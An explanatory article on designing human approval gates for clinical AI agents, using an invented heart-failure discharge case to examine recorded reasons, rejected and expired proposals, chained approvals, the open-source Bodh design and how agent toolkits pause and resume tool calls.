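# Human approval of AI agents' clinical recommendations: recording reasons, handling rejections and chaining approvals

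## Approval gates in clinical AI: the basic ideas

An approval gate is a point in a workflow that an AI agent's proposal cannot pass until a person has decided on it. Gates matter in medicine because newer AI systems read records, draft orders and write to patients as well as answering questions, so clinicians' work shifts towards checking the systems' output. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes this as a change from decision-maker to AI reviewer, someone who accepts, rejects or revises a machine's output. It also warns that people do not always review well, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

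Anyone who builds an approval gate has to decide what reason the reviewer should record, what happens to rejected work, and what happens when one approval starts the next piece of software.

### Agents, proposals and orders

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes steps towards a goal. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly describes agent systems in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* as able to plan and take autonomous actions that affect the world outside the computer. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who asks an agent to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment. The agent looks up the guidelines, assesses the risk of bleeding, checks for drug interactions and recommends a monitoring schedule. Older decision-support software would typically have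 returned only a risk score.

Dinc and Ardic treat the distinction between recommending and executing as critical, and report that many medical agents need explicit human approval for high-impact actions. Health-record software can already mark this distinction using codes from HL7, an organisation that writes standards for exchanging health data. In HL7's *RequestIntent* (2023), still a draft for trial use, a "proposal" is a suggestion that authorises nobody to act. A "plan" adds the intention that something should happen, but doesn't authorise others to do it. Only an "order" authorises action. The code therefore shows whether an entry such as "furosemide 80 mg once daily" is a suggestion or an instruction to a pharmacist. An agent behind an approval gate writes proposals, and the reviewer's approval turns a proposal into an order.

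### An invented case: a patient going home

A man with heart failure is due to leave hospital at noon, and his weight is still two kilograms above target. Agent A read his record at 8:00. It proposes doubling his daily dose of furosemide, a diuretic that makes the kidneys shed excess fluid, from 40 to 80 mg. Agent B proposes a blood test one week later to check his kidneys and potassium on the higher dose. Agent C drafts a message telling him the new dose and the test date.

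At 9:10 the laboratory files a new kidney result, which is much worse than the last one. The reviewer, a hospital doctor, opens agent A's proposal at 9:30, sees the result and rejects the proposal. More diuretic can make failing kidneys worse, and the doctor wants to know the cause of the decline first. Agent A made no error based on the 8:00 record, but that information was an hour and a half old when the doctor reviewed the proposal.

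### What separates a gate from a warning

An approval gate stops an AI system from acting on a recommendation until a person has decided whether to approve it. Pratik Dhanave, who developed the open-source medical agent system Bodh, complains in *The 21st Century Cures Act, Expressed in Go* that in most products sold as having a "human in the loop", the software has already acted on the recommendation by the time the clinician sees it. Bodh, a reference design not approved for clinical use, holds each proposal in a queue until someone decides.

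When a system sends a notification, no action waits for the reply. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a standard for showing decision support inside a patient's record, delivers its advice as "cards". Some cards only give information, while others include a suggestion that the user may accept or reject. The record software does not have to display a card, so a card alone does not block any action.

Like an approval gate, a confirmation box waits for a click, but it usually appears after the user has already chosen to act, gives them little information for judging the action, and lets them either continue or close it. Dhanave uses the term more harshly, for review screens shown when the action has already been carried out.

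*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" arrangements, where a person decides whether and how to use an output, from "human-on-the-loop" ones, where the AI starts an action and staff check some of the actions shortly afterwards. Under the second arrangement, a reviewer would have opened the heart-failure patient's case at 9:30 and found the prescription for 80 mg already at the pharmacy. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says that an audit afterwards might be enough for administrative tasks, but that decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger control points beforehand.

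### The possible outcomes of a review

A review can end in more ways than yes or no.

| Outcome | Effect on the workflow | Agent A's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The proposal takes effect as written, and any step that depends on it may start | The order for 80 mg goes to the pharmacy |
| Approve with changes | The reviewer's version takes effect in place of the agent's | The order goes out at 60 mg |
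| Reject | Nothing takes effect, and this line of work stops | The dose stays at 40 mg |
| Send back for revision | Nothing takes effect yet; the agent prepares a new proposal, which needs its own decision | Agent A reads the record again, with the new kidney result |
| Expire unanswered | The deadline passes and nothing takes effect | The dose stays at 40 mg, though nobody chose that |

American prescribing already uses a similar set of replies. When a patient runs out of refills, the pharmacy can send the prescriber a renewal request over the Surescripts network, which links clinics' record systems to pharmacies' dispensing software. No AI is involved, but the request waits for a clinician in the same way. Surescripts' *RxRenewal* lists the permitted replies as approved, approved with changes, denied, replaced and pending. In its example, a pharmacy asks for two refills of atorvastatin,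 a cholesterol drug. A reply granting six refills counts as approved with changes, and a reply that switches the patient to the brand-name product counts as replaced. No reply sends a request back for rewriting. "Pending" only postpones the decision, and the prescriber should attach a reason and the date the pharmacy can expect an answer.

Approval systems also need a rule for requests that nobody answers. Surescripts asks prescribers to reply within 48 hours, with an exception for long-term care, and not to delete a request without answering it. If the pharmacy has set an expiry date, the prescriber's system should not send a reply after that date. Similarly, in Bodh, a review that passes its deadline never resumes. These rules prevent a stale approval from taking effect, which is the right default for agent A's proposal, but they can also cause harm. If the kidney result had been normal,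 the patient would have gone home on too little diuretic because nobody opened the queue.

### Two senses of "lossless" rejection

In the first sense of the word, a rejection is "lossless" if nothing has taken effect when it is made. Dhanave uses the word this way to describe Bodh, which at the moment of refusal has sent no text message and started no later agent. Ordinary prescribing software can have the same property. NextGen's *RxChange Response Types* covers pharmacy requests to change a prescription. Approving a request makes the old medication inactive and adds a new entry, while choosing "Deny" changes neither the original medication nor the patient's records.

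"Lossless" can also mean what it means in file compression, that no information is lost. In this second sense, a rejection is lossless if the agent's work is kept for reuse or audit. Agent A gathered the patient's weights, fluid balance and past doses before making its proposal, and the doctor may want that summary again an hour later. An investigator would want the exact text that the doctor rejected.

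A system can have either property without the other. A system that deletes every refused draft is lossless only in the first sense. One that archives every draft but sends the order to the pharmacy before anyone has looked at it is lossless only in the second sense, and it puts the patient at risk.

### What can be undone

The first sense matters most where an action would be hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Few clinical actions meet all three requirements. One that does is adding a draft blood-test request to a worklist, if agent B adds the request and removes it before anyone opens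 the list.

Restoring an old copy of a file can do damage. Waghmare and Sufi ran experiments in which an agent edited a file, someone else made a legitimate change, and a recovery program then put back the saved original, erasing the later change. In a hospital, a program that restored the 8:00 medication list would likewise erase a correction that a nurse made at 8:45.

Many actions can only be compensated for, by a new action that offsets the first. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines a compensable action as one that has no exact inverse but can be followed by a second action that leaves an acceptable result, such as cancelling a booked ticket and paying the fee. The paper traces the idea to database theory, where Garcia-Molina and Salem described it in 1987. The standard clinical example is a sent prescription. Surescripts' *CancelRx and CancelRx Response* describes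 a message that tells the pharmacy to inactivate a prescription and dispense no more of it, and that preferably includes a reason. For long-term care, the message has one code for a drug that the pharmacy has not yet dispensed and another for a drug that it has, because the patient may already be taking a dispensed drug. Stopping the drug in the clinic's own record does not reliably stop the pharmacy from dispensing it. *CancelRx Case Study* cites a 2003 study in which pharmacies later dispensed 5% of the medications that clinicians had stopped.

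Other actions are final, such as giving a dose that the patient has swallowed. Agent C's message is a harder case, and the two papers disagree about it. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable because a correction can follow. Waghmare and Sufi put the delivery of content to outsiders in the most serious of their five classes, even where the sender can delete the stored message, because the recipient may already know what it said. The stricter view suits a dosing instruction better, because a patient who reads "take 80 mg" may act on it before the correction arrives.

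Sorting actions this way takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility labels for 536 software tools, and Sufi then rated a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more cautious. They also point out that a class doesn't measure harm, because an action that someone can compensate for may still hurt a patient first.

### When one approval opens the next

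In cascading approvals, one approval lets another agent act, and that agent's proposal then needs its own approval. In a strict cascade, agent B would start only after the doctor had approved the new dose, and agent C only after the doctor had approved the test. If the doctor rejected agent A's proposal, neither of the other agents would start.

If each agent must wait for the previous proposal to be approved, work may stop up to three times in one morning. A hospital might prefer to let all three agents draft at once, but then rejecting the dose leaves two proposals in the queue that depend on it. Agent C's message is now dangerous because it would give the patient a false instruction. Agent B's blood test is probably more useful than before, given the kidney result, though a week may now be too long to wait. Automatically cancelling all downstream proposals would discard the blood test,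 while leaving them all in place would mean a single click could send the false instruction to the patient.

Medicine also has chains without repeated approval. HL7's list of request codes includes the "reflex order", which software generates automatically from an earlier authorisation and the first results of acting on it, for example when a laboratory runs a second test because the first came back abnormal. The clinician's original signature covers both steps, whereas a cascade requires a fresh decision at each.

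### The machine's explanation and the reviewer's reason

A proposal can come with two kinds of explanation, which should be recorded in separate places. The first is the AI's explanation, which Kang, Yang and Amin (2025) say in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* should set out claims, evidence, uncertainty and the applicable policy. The second is the reviewer rationale, the reason a person records for approving, changing or rejecting the proposal.

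HL7's decision-support cards separate the system's recommendation from the clinician's response. *StructureDefinition CDSHooksResponse* requires each card to have a summary of under 140 characters and a named source, and allows further detail. *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback* records whether the user accepted or overrode the card. It has an optional field for the reason behind an override, but none for the reason behind an acceptance.

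Agent A's explanation might read "Weight two kilograms above target on 40 mg, last kidney result stable." The doctor's rationale might read "Kidney result filed at 9:10 shows a decline, hold the dose and find the cause." The doctor's rationale contains a fact the agent did not have. If the doctor had instead approved the proposal and pasted the agent's explanation into the reason field, the record would look complete but would not show whether anyone had checked the laboratory results.

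### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

An approval gate guarantees that someone has to decide, but not that the person is in a position to decide well. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, says that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not demonstrate effective oversight.

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen proposed a fuller standard in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, a collaboration between Duke Health and Erasmus MC. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their four conditions: the clinician needs knowledge of the system, enough time to check its output, the authority to dispute its advice, and a workable way to step in. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, cites them as epistemic capacity,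 cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

The discharge case depends on all four conditions. The doctor has to know that agent A uses the record as it was when the agent read it, and needs enough time to check for newer entries. A junior doctor must be free to refuse a dose that the software recommends, and must do so before the order is carried out. A gate helps directly with the last condition because it keeps the action from starting. The other three depend on training, staffing and rank, which a hospital has to address separately.

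In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) adapt the conditions to ask whether a particular reviewer can do a particular check. A doctor with ten minutes may have ample time to judge a proposed blood test but far too little to verify a long discharge summary. Their evidence is 64 public Reddit threads, mostly from nursing and medical forums, and they observed no AI system in use. The original commentary is also an argument about what oversight requires, so its four conditions are useful for comparing gates but are not proven to prevent harm.

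## Bodh, an open-source clinical system that waits for a reviewer

Bodh is engineer Pratik Dhanave's attempt to build an approval gate into a medical system where many AI agents pass work to each other. He wrote it in the programming language Go and described it in a series of blog posts in May 2026. It is a reference design for other engineers to study and adapt, not for use on patients. In *Building a HIPAA-Aware Medical AI Platform in Go* (HIPAA is the main US health-privacy law), Dhanave explains that the demonstration agents work with simulated answers and simple rules. He reports no trial with patients or clinicians.

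Most of the posts give one GitHub address for the code, and *FHIR R4 + HL7 v2 in Production Medical AI* gives another. Neither address opened, so the description below relies only on Dhanave's own account and the code fragments he includes.

### From proposal to decision

Bodh has 17 agents, eight for diagnosis and nine for care services such as refills and discharge follow-up. Agents cannot call each other directly. Each one puts addressed messages on a shared channel, and a central program checks them against a set of rules, such as a spending limit on tests, before delivering them. Dhanave explains in *Multi-Agent Systems in 5 Interfaces* that the gate depends on this arrangement, because a direct call between agents would leave no message to intercept.

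When an agent's work needs review, the agent addresses it to a component named `human_review` instead of to the next agent. It leaves the work itself (the payload) unchanged and adds up to six labels, which Dhanave calls metadata keys. The prefix "hitl" stands for "human in the loop". The right-hand column gives example values for a patient leaving hospital; the last three are invented.

| Key | Purpose | Example |
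|---|---|---|
| `hitl_kind` (required) | The kind of review | `discharge_review` |
| `hitl_next_to` (required) | The agent that receives the work after approval | `tcm_coordinator` |
| `hitl_next_type` (required) | The type of message that agent receives | `discharge_event` |
| `hitl_priority` | Urgency, from low to urgent | high |
| `hitl_subject` | A short label for the reviewer's queue | "Heart failure, high readmission risk" |
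| `hitl_sla_minutes` | Minutes until the review expires | 120 |

The `human_review` component records the request without reading the payload, then waits for a reviewer. The reviewer submits one of three decisions (approve, approve with modifications, or reject) and can add a reason. The component sends the original payload to the agent named in `hitl_next_to` after an approval, and sends nothing after a rejection.

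None of the six keys records when the agent read the patient's record. The envelope's only protection against a stale proposal is the deadline, which is optional. In the heart-failure case, agent A's 8:00 proposal would have expired under a 60-minute deadline before the doctor opened it at 9:30. Under a two-hour deadline, the doctor could still have approved it, and nothing in the envelope would have shown that a new kidney result had arrived.

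Each agent in Bodh has its own switch for human review. If a programmer leaves the switch off, the agent's work goes straight to the next agent. Dhanave's claim in *The 21st Century Cures Act, Expressed in Go* that no path bypasses the review gate therefore holds only for agents with the switch on. The central program could catch unreviewed work with a rule of its own, but none of the rules Dhanave lists checks whether a person has approved a message.

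### Which agents wait

Seven agents send their work to the queue when the switch is on:

| Agent | Work that waits for a reviewer |
|---|---|
| `reasoning_verifier` | A diagnosis that the software has checked |
| `cdm_planner` | A care plan for a chronic disease |
| `tcm_coordinator` | A welcome message to a patient who has just left hospital |
| `panel_manager` | A message about overdue care, such as a missed annual visit |
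| `refill_manager` | A reply to a refill request |
| `prior_auth` | The status of an insurer's prior authorisation |
| `readmission_tracker` | The hand-off of a discharged patient to follow-up care |

Dhanave's test for requiring approval is whether a human decision adds safety, and he deliberately left five agents without an approval step. He gives reasons for three. The agent that prepares charts before a visit only reads, the one that receives home-monitor readings only advises, and the one that sorts the inbox already sends urgent items to a nurse. The last reason is the weakest, because the nurse may not see an urgent message that the software has marked routine.

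The diagnostic agents raise a harder problem because they can choose tests without a reviewer's approval. In Dhanave's worked example of a 58-year-old man with a cough and fever, the software plans $220 of tests, checks them against a $500 budget and proposes pneumonia. It waits for a reviewer only at the diagnosis, because the test-planning agent is not among the seven that require review. This does no harm in a demonstration, where the tests come from a virtual catalogue, but in a hospital the same design could send a patient for an X-ray on the software's decision alone.

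Although the refill agent is gated, it automatically approves medications that are already on the patient's plan and sends only the others to the queue. Dhanave relies on an audit record and periodic sampling to check the automatic approvals after the fact.

### What the record keeps

Each decision adds an audit event to a permanent log. The event records the reviewer, the time, the kind of review, the decision, the reason and some coded identifiers. It leaves out the diagnosis, drug names, doses and test results. Dhanave argues in *Enough to Reconstruct, Never Enough to Leak* that courts, regulators and intruders may all obtain an audit log, so the log should show who did what without becoming a second copy of the medical record.

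The reason is the only field where a reviewer can write free text. In Dhanave's example, a nurse approves a care plan with the note "Spirometry frequency reduced to monthly given patient burden" (spirometry is a breathing test). A later reader can see from this what changed and why. Elsewhere, his sample approval has the reason "vitals consistent", from which a reader can't tell which measurements the nurse looked at or what they were consistent with. Bodh accepts both notes and also lets the reviewer leave the field blank.

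Dhanave expects training to keep patients' identities out of the reasons, with a filter as a backup. The filter's default patterns catch social security numbers, record numbers, phone numbers, email addresses and full dates, but not names. If the doctor in the discharge case wrote "kidney result of 2026-05-24 shows a decline", the filter would remove the date, which an investigator needs. If the doctor also included the patient's surname, the filter would leave it in.

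Two other choices weaken the log as evidence. In the sample request, the sender fills in the reviewer's identity as text, and Dhanave lists user authentication as planned. The log also "fails open", meaning that if Bodh cannot write an audit event, it notes the error elsewhere and carries on. Dhanave argues that a blocked clinician would turn to pen and paper, which leaves no trail in the system. This argument is reasonable for routine messages between agents but weaker for approvals, because an action could then reach a patient with no entry in the audit log showing who allowed it.

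### Testing "lossless on reject"

The design supports Dhanave's claim that Bodh is "lossless on reject" in the first sense, that nothing has taken effect when the reviewer rejects a recommendation. The next agent acts only on messages it receives, and `human_review` sends it none until someone approves. A rejected text message cannot go out by accident, because the agent that sends texts never receives it. In *Studying for the AIGP?*, a guide for people taking an AI governance exam, Dhanave names a test file that covers this behaviour.

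It is much less clear whether Bodh is lossless in the second sense, keeping the rejected work for reuse or audit. Dhanave writes in one place that Bodh logs the payload and drops it, and in another that the payload goes into the audit trail. But under his rule for audit events, the payload can't go into the audit trail, because the audit code never copies a message's content. An investigator with only the log could learn that a doctor rejected a care plan at 9:30 and why, but not that the plan proposed 80 mg of furosemide.

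The most likely place for the missing text is a separate database table for clinical content, which Dhanave describes in *PostgreSQL Row-Level Security Is HIPAA Defense in Depth*. An investigator with the right access could use the identifiers in the audit event to look up the payload there. But Dhanave never says that Bodh saves a payload to this table when sending it for review, and the table has no column that marks work as rejected. Bodh can only add rows to the audit log, but it can also change and delete rows in this table, so even a surviving payload might differ from the text the reviewer saw.

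Dhanave notes in *Running a HIPAA-Aware Multi-Agent Medical AI on GKE*, a post about hosting Bodh on Google's cloud, that a server restart can also erase pending reviews if Bodh holds them only in memory. He recommends a database for real use, but none of the three tables he describes is specifically for reviews. Erasing a request would still be lossless in the first sense, since nothing would take effect, but the agent's work would be gone and no reviewer would know it had been waiting.

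The agent also cannot revise what a reviewer has rejected. The three decisions do not include sending work back, and Dhanave describes no message that tells the agent about the refusal. Apache Airflow, a widely used open-source workflow tool, lets reviewers send work back, according to its manual, *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*. Bodh already returns a set of tests for rework when it would exceed the budget, but a doctor who objects to a dose cannot send it back and must start the work again some other way.

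### Approving with changes, and not answering

"Approve with modifications" has a more serious gap. According to Dhanave, approval sends on the original payload, which `human_review` neither reads nor edits. His sample request has fields for the reviewer, the decision and the reason, but none for a corrected version. If the code works as he describes, when a doctor cuts agent A's proposed dose from 80 to 60 mg, the record would show the change but the next agent would still receive the order for 80 mg.

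In the spirometry example, the audit event names `cdm_planner`, the agent that wrote the care plan, as the recipient of the approved plan. Dhanave may have meant the planner to apply the nurse's change, but he shows no step that passes the nurse's instruction to it. The repository may contain one. Until someone confirms that it does, anyone who adapts the design should treat a modified approval as a rejection followed by a new, corrected proposal.

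Expired reviews are also hard to trace. Bodh never resumes them, but Dhanave lists no decision value for expiry, and no reviewer is there to supply a reason. Dhanave's *The Right-to-Explanation Handler* describes a page that reports a case's history, with four possible statuses: pending, completed, failed and unknown. A case whose review had expired would probably stay "pending" indefinitely. His suggested audit questions include one about discharge reviews that people approved after the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that expired reviews never resume. The software could simply write its own entry, such as "expired after 120 minutes, no reviewer opened it", so that nobody mistakes the lack of a response for a clinical judgement.

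### From discharge to text message

Bodh's cascade begins when a patient leaves hospital. The `readmission_tracker` agent scores the patient's risk of being readmitted soon and, if the risk is high, requests a discharge review. The reviewer decides whether to hand the patient over to transitional care, the support that follows a hospital stay. If the reviewer approves the handover, `tcm_coordinator` receives the case and drafts a welcome message. This message needs a second approval before another agent sends it.

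The two approvals cover different questions, so the second does not recheck the first. A reviewer who sees only a polite welcome message has little reason to ask whether the patient belonged in the programme.

Rejection in a chain also has a narrower effect than the word "lossless" suggests. If the reviewer refuses the welcome message, no text goes out, but the hand-off allowed by the first approval still stands. Transitional care in Bodh includes tasks for nurses and a check of the patient's medications. The coordinator may already have started these, and someone would have to cancel them separately. Dhanave's demonstration does not test any of this with people, because a program approves every request automatically.

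Dhanave expects that a welcome review might lead to a third review, for a message about overdue care, and that a busy hospital would face hundreds of reviews a day. At three reviews each, 100 discharges would produce 300 reviews, which would take ten hours of a clinician's time at two minutes per review.

He plans to address this with a seventh key, `hitl_cascade_depth`, with a default limit of three. At the limit, Bodh would either stop without telling anyone or page the clinician on call. He had discussed the idea but not shipped it when he wrote the post. Paging is the safer choice, because a silent stop looks the same to the patient as a forgotten follow-up. The limit would control only the length of a chain. The agent for overdue care makes a separate request for each gap, so a patient with five gaps could still generate five reviews at the same depth.

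### The costs Dhanave concedes

Dhanave acknowledges that the review gate can hold up work for hours or days. He considers this delay acceptable for chronic disease but not for emergencies such as stroke or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). In emergencies, he writes, a gated AI can raise an alert but should not start treatment.

To reduce the workload, he suggests automatically approving more high-confidence cases and using a second model to put the cases most likely to need review at the top of the queue. Both rely on software to identify which proposals are safe, and a reviewer may never get to a dangerous proposal that the second model ranks low.

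He also worries that by the twelfth month reviewers will approve out of habit. To detect this, he proposes searching the recorded reasons for blanks, copied text and changes over time. Blanks will be common as long as the reason is optional. Copied text is ambiguous, because a nurse who approves ten routine refills may have the same reason for all ten.

The rejection rate is the hardest of his measures to interpret. Dhanave takes 0% as a sign of rubber-stamping and 30% as a sign that the AI is not good enough to ship, with a healthy range somewhere between. He offers no data for either figure, and the rate alone cannot support such conclusions. If reviewers reject 20 of 1,000 refill proposals, the rate is 2% whether those 20 were the only wrong ones or another 80 wrong ones reached patients. A 30% rate could likewise mean that 300 proposals were bad, or that only 50 were and an overcautious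 reviewer also refused 250 good ones.

Changes to the queue can also change the rejection rate. If 900 of those 1,000 refills were already on patients' plans and the software began approving them automatically, the same 20 rejections would come from the remaining 100, and the rate would jump from 2% to 20% even though neither the agent nor the reviewers had changed. Dhanave tracks a separate rate for each kind of review, which at least keeps refills apart from diagnoses. To learn whether the reviewers are right, a hospital would also need a second clinician to recheck a sample of approved proposals, which adds to the workload the automatic approvals were meant to reduce.

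## How agent software pauses, resumes and keeps rejected work

Bodh's queue is one engineer's design, but several technology companies have built the same kind of approval step into general software for making agents. Their manuals explain how to pause an agent and what to send it after a rejection, and they describe coding mistakes that can let a rejected action run. The manuals include sample code but no results from hospitals.

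### Pausing and resuming

An agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests from the AI model for other software to run a named function with particular inputs, such as "change order" with a patient number, a drug and a dose. The model only writes the request, so a program between the model and the tool can hold it before the function runs.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, handles approvals. The programmer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or under a stated condition. When the model calls that tool, the toolkit pauses the run and returns a list of the calls that need a decision. The application can save the paused run in a database and shut down. Once the reviewer has decided, perhaps days later, the application loads the run, enters the approval or rejection and resumes it.

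LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, also saves its state and can wait indefinitely. According to LangChain, when the software resumes, it runs the whole step again from the beginning instead of continuing from the line where it stopped.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has two mechanisms for pausing an agent's work until a person approves it. *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes Workflows, in which a task can wait months for approval without keeping an agent running. *How Code Mode works* describes an experimental system in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools. The system stops the program at any call that needs approval. After approval, the system reruns the program from the start, supplying the recorded results of earlier calls until it reaches the approved one.

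Pierre de Malliard's *Human-in-the-loop constructs for agentic workflows in healthcare and life sciences*, published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, shows four places to put the approval step: in front of all sensitive tools, inside each tool, in a separate workflow that emails an outside approver, or in a question that the tool's server sends to the user. The sample agent can look up a patient's name without approval, but it needs the user's approval to read vital signs and a supervisor's emailed approval to discharge a patient.

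The server's question relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. De Malliard's version keeps a connection open while the user decides. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) replaced that method in July. The server now ends its reply with a request for input, usually with a coded record of the paused work, and the agent's software later sends the record back with the answer. Caldeira (2026) explains in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* that the method changed because an open connection can fail if a server restarts while someone is still reading the question. That matters on a ward, where a doctor may take an hour and a half to answer.

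### What the agent receives after a rejection

De Malliard's samples return only a refusal, such as "User denied permission to run get_patient_vitals", so the agent can't tell whether it chose the wrong patient, tool or moment. His samples use a framework called Strands Agents, whose *Interrupts* shows that a programmer can replace the refusal with a custom message. The OpenAI toolkit also lets the application attach a message to each rejection, and otherwise supplies a default one.

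LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* gives the reviewer four choices: approve, edit, reject or respond. A rejection skips the tool call and can return a reason, such as "File operation not allowed in demo mode" in LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*. An edit runs the reviewer's version instead of the agent's. In the mode LangChain recommends for new agents, the model also receives a note that a person replaced the call, with the inputs actually used and the instruction "Do not re-issue your original call." If a doctor cut agent A's dose to 60 mg, the software would send the 60 mg order and notify the agent of the change. It is not certain that Bodh would do either.

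"Respond" is for answering questions the agent asks a person. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the model treats the reply as a successful result. If a doctor typed "No, leave the dose alone" as a response, the tool would not run, but the agent might still tell the patient about a new dose.

| Software | What the agent receives after a rejection | What remains stored |
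|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The reviewer's message or a default refusal | The paused run, if the application saves it |
| LangChain | A refusal, with a reason if the reviewer gives one | The saved run, if the programmer uses a database instead of temporary memory |
| Cloudflare Workflows | An error, which the programmer must pass on to the agent | Whatever the programmer writes to an audit table |
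| Cloudflare Code Mode | Notice that the run has ended | A log of the calls, by default for about 50 finished runs |
| AWS healthcare samples | A fixed refusal with no reason | A full history where the approval goes through the separate workflow |

A saved run may lack a useful record of the rejection. The sample program in OpenAI's guide saves the paused run before the reviewer answers and doesn't save it again after the last answer. The file would therefore contain agent A's proposal but not the doctor's rejection.

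Cloudflare's sample audit table has columns for the decision, the reviewer, the time and an optional reason, but not for the proposal. The sample code adds a row only for approvals, and the Reject button on the review screen always sends the reason "Declined". If a hospital copied this code and added rejections to the table, they would all have the same reason.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* has a better rule, which is to store the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences before notifying the reviewer. A rejection is then lossless in the second sense, because the agent's work is kept for reuse or audit.

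### Actions before the decision

A rejection is lossless in the first sense only if nothing has taken effect before the reviewer makes it. This is easy to get wrong in LangGraph, which repeats the whole step when it resumes. Suppose a programmer writes one step that texts the patient his new dose, asks the doctor for approval and then sends the order. The patient gets the text before the doctor has seen the proposal. When the doctor answers, the step restarts and the patient gets the text again, even if the answer was no.

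The remedy is to put every action that affects outside systems after the approval gate, preferably in a step of its own, as LangChain advises. The programmer also has to consider actions that run alongside the gated one. In Strands Agents, if a model makes several tool calls at once and only one needs approval, the others run without waiting. An agent that requested the dose change and the message to the patient together could therefore send the message while the dose change was still awaiting approval.

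LangChain lets a programmer require review only when some condition is true, but the software checks the condition again on resuming. LangChain warns that if the condition has become false, the software runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose a hospital required review only when the latest kidney result was more than an hour old. Agent A's proposal would pause at 8:00 because the last result was from the day before. If the laboratory filed a new result at 9:10, the condition would be false by 9:30, and the order for 80 mg would go to the pharmacy despite the doctor's rejection. The condition should therefore depend only on things that can't change during the wait, such as the proposed dose.

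### Actions that happen twice

Even an approved action can run twice. A program may send an order, crash before recording that it did so, and send the order again when it restarts. LangChain describes another case, in which a reviewer's software submits several answers together and one is invalid. The tools for the valid answers may run but still appear to be waiting, and submitting those answers again runs the tools again. Under the new MCP standard, resuming means repeating the original request. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* reports May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect.

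An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. "Set furosemide to 80 mg" is idempotent, but "increase furosemide by 40 mg" is not, because doing it twice raises a 40 mg dose to 120 mg instead of 80 mg.

Some actions, such as sending a text, can't be reworded in this way, but the sender can attach an idempotency key, a unique label such as "patient 17, dose proposal, version 2". The receiving system stores the key when it acts. If the same key arrives again, the system returns its earlier answer without acting again. This works only if the sender reuses the key on every retry and the receiver checks it, which an old pharmacy system may not do. In that case, the agent's software should at least look for an existing order before creating another.

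### Approval of one exact version

An approval should cover one exact proposal for one patient. In the OpenAI toolkit, an approval normally covers one tool call, but the programmer can extend it to every later call to the same tool in that run.

In De Malliard's discharge sample, one approval lets the agent discharge any patient in the same session without asking again, because the code marks the session as approved without recording a patient number. This is demonstration code, and his samples for gates inside tools avoid the problem by storing each approval with the patient's number. The discharge sample also conflicts with AWS's general guidance, under which a standing approval should cover only a specific command, set of inputs or resource, and someone must be able to revoke it. Under the same guidance, higher-risk operations should be ineligible for standing approval or need regular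 reconfirmation.

Model Context Protocol describes a way to tie an answer to one request. The record of the paused work should include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest, which is a code computed from the important parts of the request. The server should check all three when the record comes back. If someone changes the dose from 80 to 100 mg during the pause, the digest no longer matches and the server rejects the request. The digest doesn't stop someone from using the same approval twice, so the server also has to record when an approval has been used.

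The protection depends on what goes into the digest. In Caldeira's demonstration, a person approves a change to a database. The software ties the approval to the names of the database and the script that will change it, and the approval expires after five minutes. As he describes it, the check doesn't cover the script's contents, so the approval would still hold if someone edited the script but kept its name. A medical system would need to include the drug, dose, frequency and route in the digest, because "furosemide change for patient 17" would fit many different orders.

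A digest of the proposal can't detect a change in the patient. Agent A's proposal was still for 80 mg after the laboratory filed the new kidney result. LangChain therefore advises rereading outside information after a long pause, before acting on an approval. Duke's governance framework ClinGuard uses hashes, a similar kind of code, to detect stale data.

Cloudflare's Code Mode makes rereading harder because it normally replays recorded results. A program that read the kidney result at 8:00 would get that same result when it resumed at 9:30. The programmer can mark a lookup to run again on resuming. If the new result leads the program to make a different call, the system stops the run with an error, which is a safe outcome here.

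The agent may also change while a proposal waits. OpenAI recommends saving a version number with the paused run, because a new model or a redefined tool may not be compatible with the old run.

### When nobody answers

A timeout should never count as consent, but a small coding mistake can make it do so. Cloudflare's basic example, which handles an expense claim, waits seven days for an approval and then processes the claim without checking that an approval exists. Another example on the same page treats a missing approval as a timeout and stops with an error. Software copied from the basic example alone could pay every claim that nobody had looked at.

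AWS recommends blocking the action if nobody responds. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the same advice for cybersecurity work. Because blocking can delay a necessary treatment, a hospital's system should try to reach someone before the deadline. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. If an agent made a proposal at 8:00 for a patient leaving at noon, that reminder would arrive as he left. A better schedule would remind the doctor at 9:00, page a colleague at 10:00 and let the proposal expire at 11:00, leaving the dose unchanged and telling the ward that nobody has decided.

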